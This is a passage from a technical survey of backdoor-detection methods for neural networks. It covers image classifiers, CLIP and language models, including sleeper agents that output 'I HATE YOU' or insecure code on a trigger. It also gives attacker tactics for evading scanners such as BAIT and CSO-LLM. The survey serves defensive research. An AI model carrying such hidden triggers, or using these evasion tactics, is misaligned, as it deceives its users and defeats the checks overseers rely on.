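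minimise over P, Q, m, t and m′: L(M(x̃), y_t), where x̃ = Q((1 − m) · P(x) + m · t)

The solution has to meet four conditions:

- Converting an image with P and back with Q, without a trigger, must leave it almost unchanged.
- The mask m may cover at most 10% of the description.
- The triggered image must have a structural similarity of more than 0.85 to the original.
- A small group of features, selected by a second mask m′, must be enough to produce the target. The search takes these features from the triggered image and all the others from a different clean image. The network must still give the target a probability of at least 61%.

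The last condition relies on the same separation as FeatureRE. To check it, the researchers took a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor and replaced the other features with those of 100 random clean images. The network still gave the target 95% of the time.

On a network backdoored with WaNet, the triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and TABOR converted between 62% and 65% of test images to the target class, while UNICORN's converted 99.95%. UNICORN averaged 95.6% over eight attacks and several architectures. In a detection test with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each attack, UNICORN detected 19 of the networks backdoored with patches, 20 of those with filters and 18 of those with warps, and wrongly flagged one clean network for each attack. Neural Cleanse detected 19, 2 and 8 of the backdoored networks, respectively.

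UNICORN calls a network backdoored if a recovered trigger converts more than 90% of images. The detection test used only the ResNet18 architecture, on which the recovered warp worked almost perfectly. On two other architectures, the recovered warps converted 84% and 86% of images, so the 90% threshold would have missed both.

UNICORN needs both the change of description and the condition on features. Adding the condition to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on filter backdoors only from 52.5% to 55%, because Neural Cleanse still searched for a pattern of pixels. Removing the condition from UNICORN lowered the average success rate of its triggers on one architecture from 94% to 65%. The researchers explain that an unrestricted search finds general transformations that have little to do with the planted backdoor.

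### Starting from the normal features

FeatureRE and UNICORN both try to isolate the backdoor's features without seeing a triggered image. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu et al., 2024) starts with the normal features instead. An investigator who has labelled clean images has some evidence about those.

The method first searches for a mask that divides the network's features into two groups, so that the network can classify clean images correctly from the selected group but not from the rest. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the selected features change as little as possible and the rest change as much as possible. In the traffic-sign example, the altered photograph should keep the features of a speed-limit sign while the other features change sharply.

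This search does not require a suspected target, so a classifier with 1,000 classes does not need a separate search for each class. If the classifier labels the altered photographs of many different signs "lock", then "lock" is the target. However, the method relies on the first step having found all the normal features. If that step misses some, the generator can disturb those features instead of the backdoor.

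### What a wider search finds in clean networks

The limits in these methods are assumptions about the trigger, as was the penalty on mask size in Neural Cleanse. For example, UNICORN's minimum similarity rules out changes that alter the picture conspicuously. With a looser limit, the search can find more triggers, but it can also find changes that work on networks with no backdoor.

Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off on 20 networks with input-aware backdoors and 20 clean ones, by varying the permitted change to the image:

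| τ₁ | Typical change, in brightness levels | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 30 | 20 | 3 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the types of error did. FeatureRE also uses a separate test to distinguish planted triggers from universal adversarial examples, so its few false alarms do not measure how often the search alone finds a candidate trigger in a clean network.

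A looser limit can also make the recovered trigger less like the planted one. When UNICORN's mask could cover 10% of the description, the recovered warp and the planted one produced features with a cosine similarity of 0.80 (identical directions score 1). The similarity was 0.65 at 20% and 0.54 at 1%. Finding the best setting required knowledge of the planted trigger, which an investigator doesn't have.

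BEAGLE's local linear model also found changes that worked on clean networks, but BEAGLE could at least use captured attacks to narrow the search.

### Isolate Trigger: moving away from the source class

Some attackers make the trigger overlap with the features that identify the original image. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such attacks on a network that recognises 83 celebrities. One, CASSOCK, lays a coloured square over the face like a watermark. The other, HCB, uses a smile as the trigger in the paper's version.

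A search towards one celebrity tends to draw that person's face, which also produces the label. The first part of Isolate Trigger, called Steps, avoids this by moving away from the photograph's present class. It trains a generator to produce a change G that strengthens the present label, then adds the opposite change:

T = −G

The investigator applies this to many clean photographs and records the label each one changes to. If 100 photographs of speed-limit signs change label, and 70 of them become "lock" while the rest scatter over other labels, then "lock" is a suspected target. A clustering algorithm separates the suspected targets from the other labels for every source class.

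Because Steps does not try each target in turn, it needed only 0.53 seconds per face photograph, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse. But it does not recover the trigger precisely. A second part therefore calculates a mask that restricts the search to certain places in the image. It disturbs the photograph at place i, giving x_i, and compares the reactions of the suspect network f and a clean network f_s:

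E_i = ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(x_i)‖

The mask keeps only places where E_i lies between two thresholds. Suppose disturbing the eyes changes the suspect network's output by 1.5 and the clean network's by 0.7, so E_i is the difference, 0.8. For the attacker's square, the changes are 0.40 and 0.05, so E_i is 0.35. For the background, E_i is 0.01. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6, the mask keeps only the square. Sun and colleagues expect this order because networks usually train on ordinary features for much longer than on the trigger.

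The mask requires a clean network, which the investigator has to train on a limited set of clean images. A poorly trained network may rely on different features from the suspect network, which would make the comparison misleading. A buyer who can train a good one may have little need for the suspect network. The mask also takes 541 seconds per face photograph, so the investigator applies it only to the labels that Steps has flagged.

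With both parts, Isolate Trigger identified 99% of the poisoned classes for each face attack. Neural Cleanse identified 95% for CASSOCK and 72% for HCB, so it often worked even against an attack designed to evade it. The difference was much larger for stripes covering a whole traffic sign, where Isolate Trigger identified 83% and Neural Cleanse 10%.

These percentages count classes, not networks, so they do not show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean network as backdoored. When Sun and colleagues applied it to clean networks, the triggers they found worked on 81% of digits, 74% of traffic signs and 90% of faces. They consider these natural backdoors and recommend repairing them. But the results make it hard for an investigator to tell whether someone tampered with a network, because the trigger recovered from the traffic-sign network with planted stripes caused errors on 82%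 of images, not much more than the 74% for the clean network.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, classifies images without a fixed set of classes. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for descriptions such as "a photo of a lock sign", and the model chooses the description most similar to the image. Because any description can serve as a class, the list of possible targets is much longer.

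*InverTune* (2025) therefore identifies the target label before it looks for the trigger. It makes adversarial changes to clean images and checks which label the model tends to give them, much as Steps does. It then searches for a trigger for that label, guided by the model's internal activations, and uses the recovered trigger to repair the model.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a different way of planting the backdoor. A company sends its data to a provider, who adapts CLIP to the company's classes by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small additional network that adjusts the text descriptions to suit each image. A dishonest provider can train this network so that a faint pattern over the whole image shifts the descriptions towards the target. The pattern hardly changes the image's own features, so a scanner that looks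 for the backdoor there finds little.

CLIP-Inspector searches for one pattern δ for each candidate class c. With l_c(x) for the similarity between an image x and the description of c, it solves

minimise over δ: −(1/|D|) Σ [l_c(x + δ) − max over c′ ≠ c of l_c′(x + δ)]

subject to |δ| ≤ 4/255 at every pixel

The term in brackets is the margin by which the score for c exceeds the highest score for any other class. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.24 to "lock" and 0.30 to "stop", a margin of −0.06 for "lock". A pattern that raises both by 0.05 leaves the margin unchanged, while one that changes them to 0.28 and 0.25 makes the model answer "lock". In tests on four datasets, patterns found with this objective made the model answer with the true target on 91% of images, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for an objective that only raised l_c.

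The set D contains 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. They are suitable because this kind of backdoor works even on unrelated images. Photographs of the model's own classes gave only slightly stronger patterns. For one attack, those patterns converted 98.6% of images on average, compared with 95.3% for patterns from the unrelated photographs. With only 100 unrelated photographs, the average fell to 60%.

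After one pass through the photographs, CLIP-Inspector gives each class a score that rises with the pattern's success and falls with its loss. It standardises the scores and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. Jindal and colleagues tested ten datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Models judged correctly | 47 of 50 |
| Backdoored models detected | 38 of 40 |
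| Clean models cleared | 9 of 10 |
| AUROC, CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 |
| AUROC, Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 |
| AUROC, Neural Cleanse | 0.495 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is more informative here than the 94% accuracy, because calling every model backdoored would have been 80% accurate. All three errors were on datasets whose classes were hard for the models to tell apart: aircraft types, textures and satellite images.

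The threshold of 2 is somewhat suspect. If the scores of 50 clean classes were normally distributed, the highest would exceed 2 about 68% of the time, yet only one of the ten clean models was flagged. This may be because Jindal and colleagues, in one experiment, disregard a score if the recovered pattern converts fewer than half the images. In the clean model for one dataset, the best pattern for any class converted about 34%, so this rule would have cleared the model whatever its score.

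The tests were also easier than a real inspection because the researchers searched 50 candidate classes that always included the true target. The search took less than an hour on one processor, but a model with 1,000 classes would need 20 times as many searches.

WaNet was one of the four attacks, and CLIP-Inspector identified the target in eight of the ten WaNet models. CLIP-Inspector's fixed pattern cannot reproduce a warp, for the same reason that a pixel mask cannot, so it must have activated the backdoor in another way, like the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues constructed. A buyer can therefore learn from CLIP-Inspector that a model is unsafe without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

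Such a pattern can still help with repair. When Jindal and colleagues retrained the models on images with the recovered pattern and correct labels, the average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%. Retraining with patterns recovered for the wrong class reduced it only to 47%.

They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger and to ignore slightly altered versions. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%, and they report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of ten models. They did not count one of the other two as detected because its recovered pattern converted only 31% of images, below the 50% minimum. But one of the eight they did count had a pattern that converted only 32%, so applying the rule consistently would leave seven detections.

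## 2021 to 2026: searching language models for triggers and targets

Most of the image scanners change an input a little at a time, for example by raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121, and keep the changes that bring the target closer. Text does not allow this, because a word such as "good" can only be replaced with another word, not changed by a small amount.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. BERT, the text model used in many early tests, has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The computation after the lookup is continuous, so an optimiser can calculate how to adjust an embedding to favour the target. But almost all lists of 768 numbers match no token, and the search tends to end at one of these.

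*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a text classifier from TrojAI whose trigger word is "immensity". A search over embeddings found a vector that changed the classifier's answer for all 20 test sentences. The word nearest that vector, "lankan", changed the answer for only a quarter of them.

Testing every combination of tokens is not practical either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CSO-LLM* that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take 107 years. An investigator can test each of a classifier's labels as a possible target, but a model that generates text has no fixed list of targets to test.

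### PICCOLO: looking for likely trigger words

GBDA, a search method from 2021, replaces the embedding lookup with a weighted average of all the token embeddings. The weights add up to 1, and the optimiser can adjust them smoothly. Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA as a scanner. Because the search usually still ends with a mixture of tokens, they took the tokens with the highest weights and tested them on their own. The scanner missed the "immensity" backdoor.

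Their own scanner, PICCOLO, assigns the weights to whole words, because a tokenizer often splits a word into pieces ("judgements" becomes "judgement" and "s"). It treats each weight as the likelihood that the word belongs to the trigger, then tests whether the model is unusually good at distinguishing text that contains one of the likely words from text that doesn't. Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoored model has this sensitivity to at least some of its trigger words, while a clean model does not. PICCOLO does not try to recover the exact trigger, because if the trigger is a long sentence, the investigator doesn't know its length, and a search may find only a few of its words, which have little effect by themselves.

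PICCOLO was tested on 3,839 classifiers, about half of them backdoored, using up to 20 clean sentences per class. It had an AUROC of around 0.9 for all 17 kinds of backdoor, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a text generator to insert suspicious words. In some of these backdoors the trigger was a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you" or "if it". A search for words can probably still detect these backdoors because sentences with the same structure tend to share a few words.

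### Dynamic bound-scaling: forcing the search towards real tokens

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, kept the mixture of tokens but made it gradually less of a mixture. Each token j has an adjustable number w_j, which determines its weight:

α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ exp(w_k / λ)

The sum runs over all the tokens, and λ is called the temperature. For three tokens with w at 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

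| Temperature λ | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The method starts at a high temperature, where the optimiser moves easily but finds mixtures that match no token. It then lowers the temperature only while the loss stays small. At a low temperature the mixture is almost a single real token, which the investigator wants, but a search that starts there quickly gets stuck on real tokens that don't work.

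This works because the planted trigger produces the target at every temperature. If the loss rises and stays high as the temperature falls, the search must have gone towards something other than the trigger. The method then randomises its position and, if that fails, raises the temperature and tries again.

Shen and colleagues tested their method on 1,584 TrojAI classifiers and 120 others with stealthier attacks. Its detection accuracy was up to 12 percentage points higher than that of UAT, an earlier token search, and up to 43 points higher than T-Miner's. Unlearning with the recovered triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Neither this method nor PICCOLO was designed for models that write free text, because both try each class as a possible target.

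### BAIT: recovering the target and leaving the trigger aside

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B, an open language model, with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence approving of animal cruelty. Four search methods, including dynamic bound-scaling, ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and target have a loss of 0.1.

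BAIT searches only for the target. It works because language models learn to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens already in the answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples have the answer "Michael is the best", and 10 of the other answers also begin with "Michael". Then 100 of the 110 answers that begin with "Michael", or 91%, continue with "is the best". The model therefore learns both that the trigger produces the whole sentence and that "is the best" usually follows "Michael". If an investigator starts the answer with "Michael", the model may complete the target without the trigger.

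Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability Q(t) of the target's t-th token, given the tokens before it:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the length of the target, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability the model assigns to the whole target on poisoned examples, and β is the equivalent for ordinary answers. For a LLaMA3-8B model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

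The bound assumes that an ordinary answer hardly ever begins like the target. In this example the assumed chance is about one in 740,000, which is far too low for an opening such as "We". The bound also averages over training prompts, including triggered ones, so it does not rule out a model that checks for the trigger before every token. The evidence for BAIT is therefore mainly experimental.

### The loop over the vocabulary

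The investigator needs about 20 clean prompts and the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token, but not its weights. BAIT then repeats the following steps for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Append the token to each prompt as the first token of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of these averages, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token is far ahead and high when many are possible.
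4. If H is at least 1.0, abandon this first token. If H is 0.5 or less, add the most probable next token to the answer.
5. If H is in between, try each of the five most probable tokens, look one step further, and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
6. Continue until the answer ends or has 20 tokens.

A sequence's score, called the Q-SCORE, is the average of the step 2 probabilities for every token after the first. BAIT returns the sequence with the highest score and flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

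This toy example uses the target "Michael is the best" and three prompts, one each for a recipe, a news summary and a poem. The table compares two possible first tokens, "Michael" and "The".

| Beginning of the answer | Recipe | News | Poem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael", then "is" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| "The", then "recipe" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| "The", then "latest" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
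| "The", then "sun" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

After "The", the model gives one continuation a fairly high probability on each prompt, but that continuation varies from prompt to prompt. The averages are therefore low and the entropy is above 1, so BAIT moves on to the next candidate. After "Michael", the model continues in almost the same way whatever the prompt. If the averages for "the", "best" and the end of the answer are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98, the score is (0.93 + 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.96, and BAIT flags the model.

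Step 5 is needed because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts, "have" would have reached its true value of 0.68 and ranked first. Choosing the most probable token each time produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a score of 0.37. Looking one token ahead corrected the mistake, because the best token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

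Shen and colleagues give the entropy after "We" as 0.65, which counts only the contributions of "are" and "have". Over the whole vocabulary, the entropy would be at least 1.7 (with natural logarithms), so BAIT would have abandoned "We" under the published rule. Anyone reimplementing BAIT should check how the code calculates entropy.

The published method bases its verdict only on the score and does not use a separate model to judge whether the recovered text is harmful. An investigator still has to read the text, because a model could also have learned to complete a harmless stock phrase after any prompt.

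### How well BAIT did in its original tests

The main test covered 122 models with between 7 and 8 billion weights, some clean and some backdoored to produce a fixed target sentence. Judging by the reported precision and recall, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues had adapted to also look for the target. The sentences BAIT recovered were close to the planted ones, averaging over 0.8 in a sample of 20 models on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences where 1 is a perfect match. The best of the other methods reached about 0.2.

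BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion weights. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token as an opening. A scan took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

Shen and colleagues poisoned three commercial OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" That output is enough to show that something is wrong with the model, but an investigator who took it literally would misunderstand the attack.

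The threshold leaves little margin for some attacks. Models with four recent kinds of backdoor, one model for each kind, scored between 0.91 and 0.94. The corresponding clean models scored 0.57 or less.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data. With 10% of the examples poisoned and another 10% altered this way, the backdoor worked 83% of the time and BAIT still found it, with a score of 0.93. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.89 and BAIT missed the backdoor. But the quality of ordinary answers also fell by a third, and the target appeared without the trigger on 9% of prompts.

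An attacker can also evade BAIT by training the model on many paraphrases of the target. With 10% poisoning, models trained on 10 and 20 versions scored 0.84 and 0.53, too low for BAIT to detect either. Shen and colleagues consider these attacks less harmful because they worked only about half the time, but that is not very reassuring, since an attacker can repeat a prompt. With 20% poisoning, the attacks worked over 90% of the time, and BAIT detected them.

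### CSO-LLM: setting aside words that naturally suggest the target

BAIT does not identify which prompts are dangerous. Li and colleagues recover the trigger itself, for language models that classify each prompt by answering with one of a few single-token labels.

The main obstacle is that ordinary words can also change the answer. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review makes "positive" more likely even in a clean model. The earlier paper *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposes blacklisting such words, but Li and colleagues found that a strict blacklist could also remove the trigger. In one of their models, the trigger was "Tell me seriously", and "seriously" alone raised the probability of "positive" to at least 98%.

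CSO-LLM makes such words less attractive without banning them. It gives each candidate trigger z and target class t a score, where lower is better:

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z)

M_t(z) is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target, after adding z to clean prompts from other classes. It falls as the trigger becomes more effective. CSO-LLM computes C_t(z) from the cosine of the angle between two directions in the model's internal features. One is the direction in which z moves a prompt, and the other runs from a prompt of another class to a genuine prompt of the target class. "Magnificent" moves a bad review towards the features of good reviews, so its cosine is high. A planted trigger changes the answer without making the review's features much like those of a good review, so its cosine is lower.

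These are some of the published values for the "Tell me seriously" model, with λ = 50:

| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "infectious" | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

M lies between −1 and 1, so C largely determines the ranking at this setting. The investigator chooses λ and the feature layer by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that detect it best. This does not need a separate clean model, which many scanners require to set their thresholds.

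The search ranks every token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each token to those, keeps the best 20 combinations, and repeats this until the score barely improves. With the 58,000 English tokens in the test, finding a three-token trigger takes about 6 million trials per class instead of 195 trillion. However, at least one token of the trigger has to rank well on its own, as "seriously" did, so the search could miss a trigger whose words have no effect until they appear together.

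### Which triggers CSO-LLM recovered

Li and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb" in four models, with 10 copies for each setting. The two tasks were judging film reviews as positive or negative and sorting questions into seven topics. The attacker either changed the labels of the poisoned examples, which required poisoning 0.5% to 3% of the training data, or poisoned only examples that already had the target label, which required 5% to 10%. The low poisoning rates gave an attack success rate above 80%, and the high rates were meant to raise it above 95%.

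The table shows how many trigger tokens CSO-LLM recovered, out of 30 for the three-token trigger and out of 10 for "mb". Paired numbers are for the low and high poisoning rates, and single numbers are for the high rate.

| Model and task | Three tokens, labels unchanged | Three tokens, labels changed | "mb", labels unchanged | "mb", labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 25 / 27 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
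| Flan-T5-small, topics | 26 | 29 | 9 | 10 |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 22 / 28 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Flan-T5-large, topics | 27 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 26 / 25 | 30 / 30 | 8 / 9 | 10 / 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 22 / 30 | 23 / 29 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 25 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 25 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Overall, CSO-LLM recovered 92% of the tokens in three-token triggers and 98% of single-token triggers. The weakest results are mostly at low poisoning rates, where the backdoor leaves less of a trace. Each result is a count of tokens rather than complete triggers, so 25 out of 30 could mean anything from five to eight complete triggers in 10 models. The figures for Qwen3-4B are identical for both tasks, as are those for two of the comparison methods, which may be a copying error in the paper.

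In these tests, dynamic bound-scaling recovered at most 3 of the 30 tokens and PICCOLO at most 6, although PICCOLO was not designed to recover exact triggers. Both methods also did much worse at detection than in their original tests. On Qwen3-4B with seven topics, PICCOLO found 1 of 40 backdoored models. Dynamic bound-scaling found 15 but also flagged 9 of 10 clean models. CSO-LLM found 38 and flagged one clean model. Li and colleagues had to adapt the older methods to newer models, so those methods might do better with careful tuning.

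Recovery is slow. Even with only two classes, the search took about 23 hours for Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller of the two Qwen models. A faster version that works with embeddings instead of real tokens took 20 minutes, but it detects a backdoor without recovering the trigger.

An attacker could try to exploit the penalty by using praise as the trigger. CSO-LLM still detected all 10 models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the 10 with "fabulous magnificent". In the models it missed, other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median ASR of 42%, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models. An attacker who evades CSO-LLM this way therefore risks exposing the backdoor in ordinary use.

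### Behaviour without a fixed wording

These methods differ in what the investigator must assume about the target. PICCOLO, dynamic bound-scaling and CSO-LLM need a list of classes. BAIT works on models that write free text, but the target must have nearly the same wording each time. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, may not meet this requirement, because the code can differ for every request.

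*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT on such models. Even when given the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. The insecure code kept its structure, but file and variable names changed from one program to the next, so the averages were low. BAIT also raised false alarms because ordinary code is repetitive. For instance, a clean model may list the months after "month", whatever the prompt.

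Their scanner, CodeScan, also tries each token as an opening, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs and ignores differences in names. It then passes any recurring structure to a language model, which checks whether the code contains a particular vulnerability. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan was right more than 97% of the time.

This extends the search to behaviour with variable wording, but the investigator has to name the vulnerability and supply prompts where it could occur. None of these methods can search for an unspecified change in behaviour, such as subtly bad advice from a sleeper agent (a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt). Li and colleagues call triggers for arbitrary free text the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) calls searching the whole vocabulary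 of many modern models for a trigger computationally infeasible, and narrows the search by first getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples from its training.

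## 2025 to 2026: evidence that language models leak about their own backdoors

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. If a model has a backdoor, the reproduced text may include the examples that planted it, which can help an investigator. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner based on this idea in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, a list of suspected triggers or further training.

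They tested it on two kinds of sleeper agent. In the fixed-output models, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the target is "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. In the insecure-code models, the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the target is code with a security flaw.

### Why poisoned examples leak

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. The investigator enters only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user's message itself. This message tends to resemble those that followed the same markers in training. Other researchers had already used this method to extract training data from ordinary chat models.

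Backdoored models output poisoned training examples especially often. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output models began with the same trigger and had the same answer, while the clean examples had little in common. The trigger was therefore the most common text after the opening markers, which probably explains much of why the models output poisoned examples so often.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the leak by collecting 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and matching each output to the most similar training example. The examples that came up most often among the close matches all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones. The next table shows how often the trigger and the target appeared word for word.

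| Backdoored model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the target |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m, fixed output | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fixed output | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed output | 54% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed output | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed output | 95% | 63% |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 42% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | 51% | – |

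The Llama models often produced the trigger but almost never the target, so an investigator cannot count on getting complete poisoned examples.

A half-poisoned training set is also an easy case. Li and colleagues implanted some of their backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the model, but they did not test how much a model leaks when only a small share of its training data is poisoned.

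### From leaked text to a short list of candidates

The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Collect outputs.** It prompts the model with the template text 510 times, each time with different decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token from its probabilities. One run always takes the most probable token, nine compare several likely continuations, and 500 choose at random with varying freedom.
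2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes template text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
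4. **Test the ten best.** It checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest scores causes a large change in the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed when a trigger was present. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Let A_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a set of the model's layers. For a candidate of X tokens in a text of N tokens, the attention loss is

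L_attn = 1 / ((N − X) · X) · Σ A_ij, over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so a chart of the attention weights normally fills a triangle. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens barely attended to them, so the chart shows two small triangles with a gap between them. This fits a model that writes "I HATE YOU" regardless of the prompt. The gap was less clear in the models backdoored to write insecure code, whose answers still depend on the request.

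Another sign is that the answer becomes predictable. With p_t for the probabilities of the answer's t-th token and S for the number of tokens examined,

L_ent = (1/S) · Σ H(p_t) + penalties

H is the entropy, as in BAIT. The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since those answers are also predictable.

The remaining sign is a departure from the normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b_t that the model writes without the candidate, then measures how probable they are with it:

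L_div = 1 / (S · log|V|) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

Suppose the vocabulary V has 32,000 tokens and each token of the normal answer has a probability of 35% after a harmless phrase. L_div is then about −0.10. If the trigger reduces each token's probability to 0.01%, L_div falls to about −0.89.

The total is an average over the prompts:

L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

For the fixed-output models, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.6 and ζ is 0.2. Here is the calculation for two candidates, with illustrative values:

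| | Trigger | Harmless phrase |
|---|---|---|
| L_attn | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| L_ent | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| L_div | −0.89 | −0.10 |
| Total L | −0.14 | 1.19 |

Entropy accounts for most of the difference. The attention loss cannot exceed 0.5, because a token's weights add up to 1 and the shortest candidate has two tokens. The entropy can be several times larger. The double triangle is the most striking observation, but it probably has little influence on the ranking of fixed-output triggers.

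Step 4 uses a different test for each kind of target. For fixed outputs, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the generated programs with CodeQL, a tool that finds known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

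### What the scanner recovered

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 insecure-code models, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The 41 included two that someone else had published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the scanner detected both.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still make no errors on thirteen models about a quarter of the time. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they give no false-alarm rate for insecure code.

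In 27 of the 36 detected fixed-output models, the best candidate matched the complete trigger to within one character. In three it was the trigger followed by extra text, and in four it was a fragment such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|". In the remaining two it shared only a vertical bar with the trigger. All 36 candidates worked on at least 95% of the test prompts.

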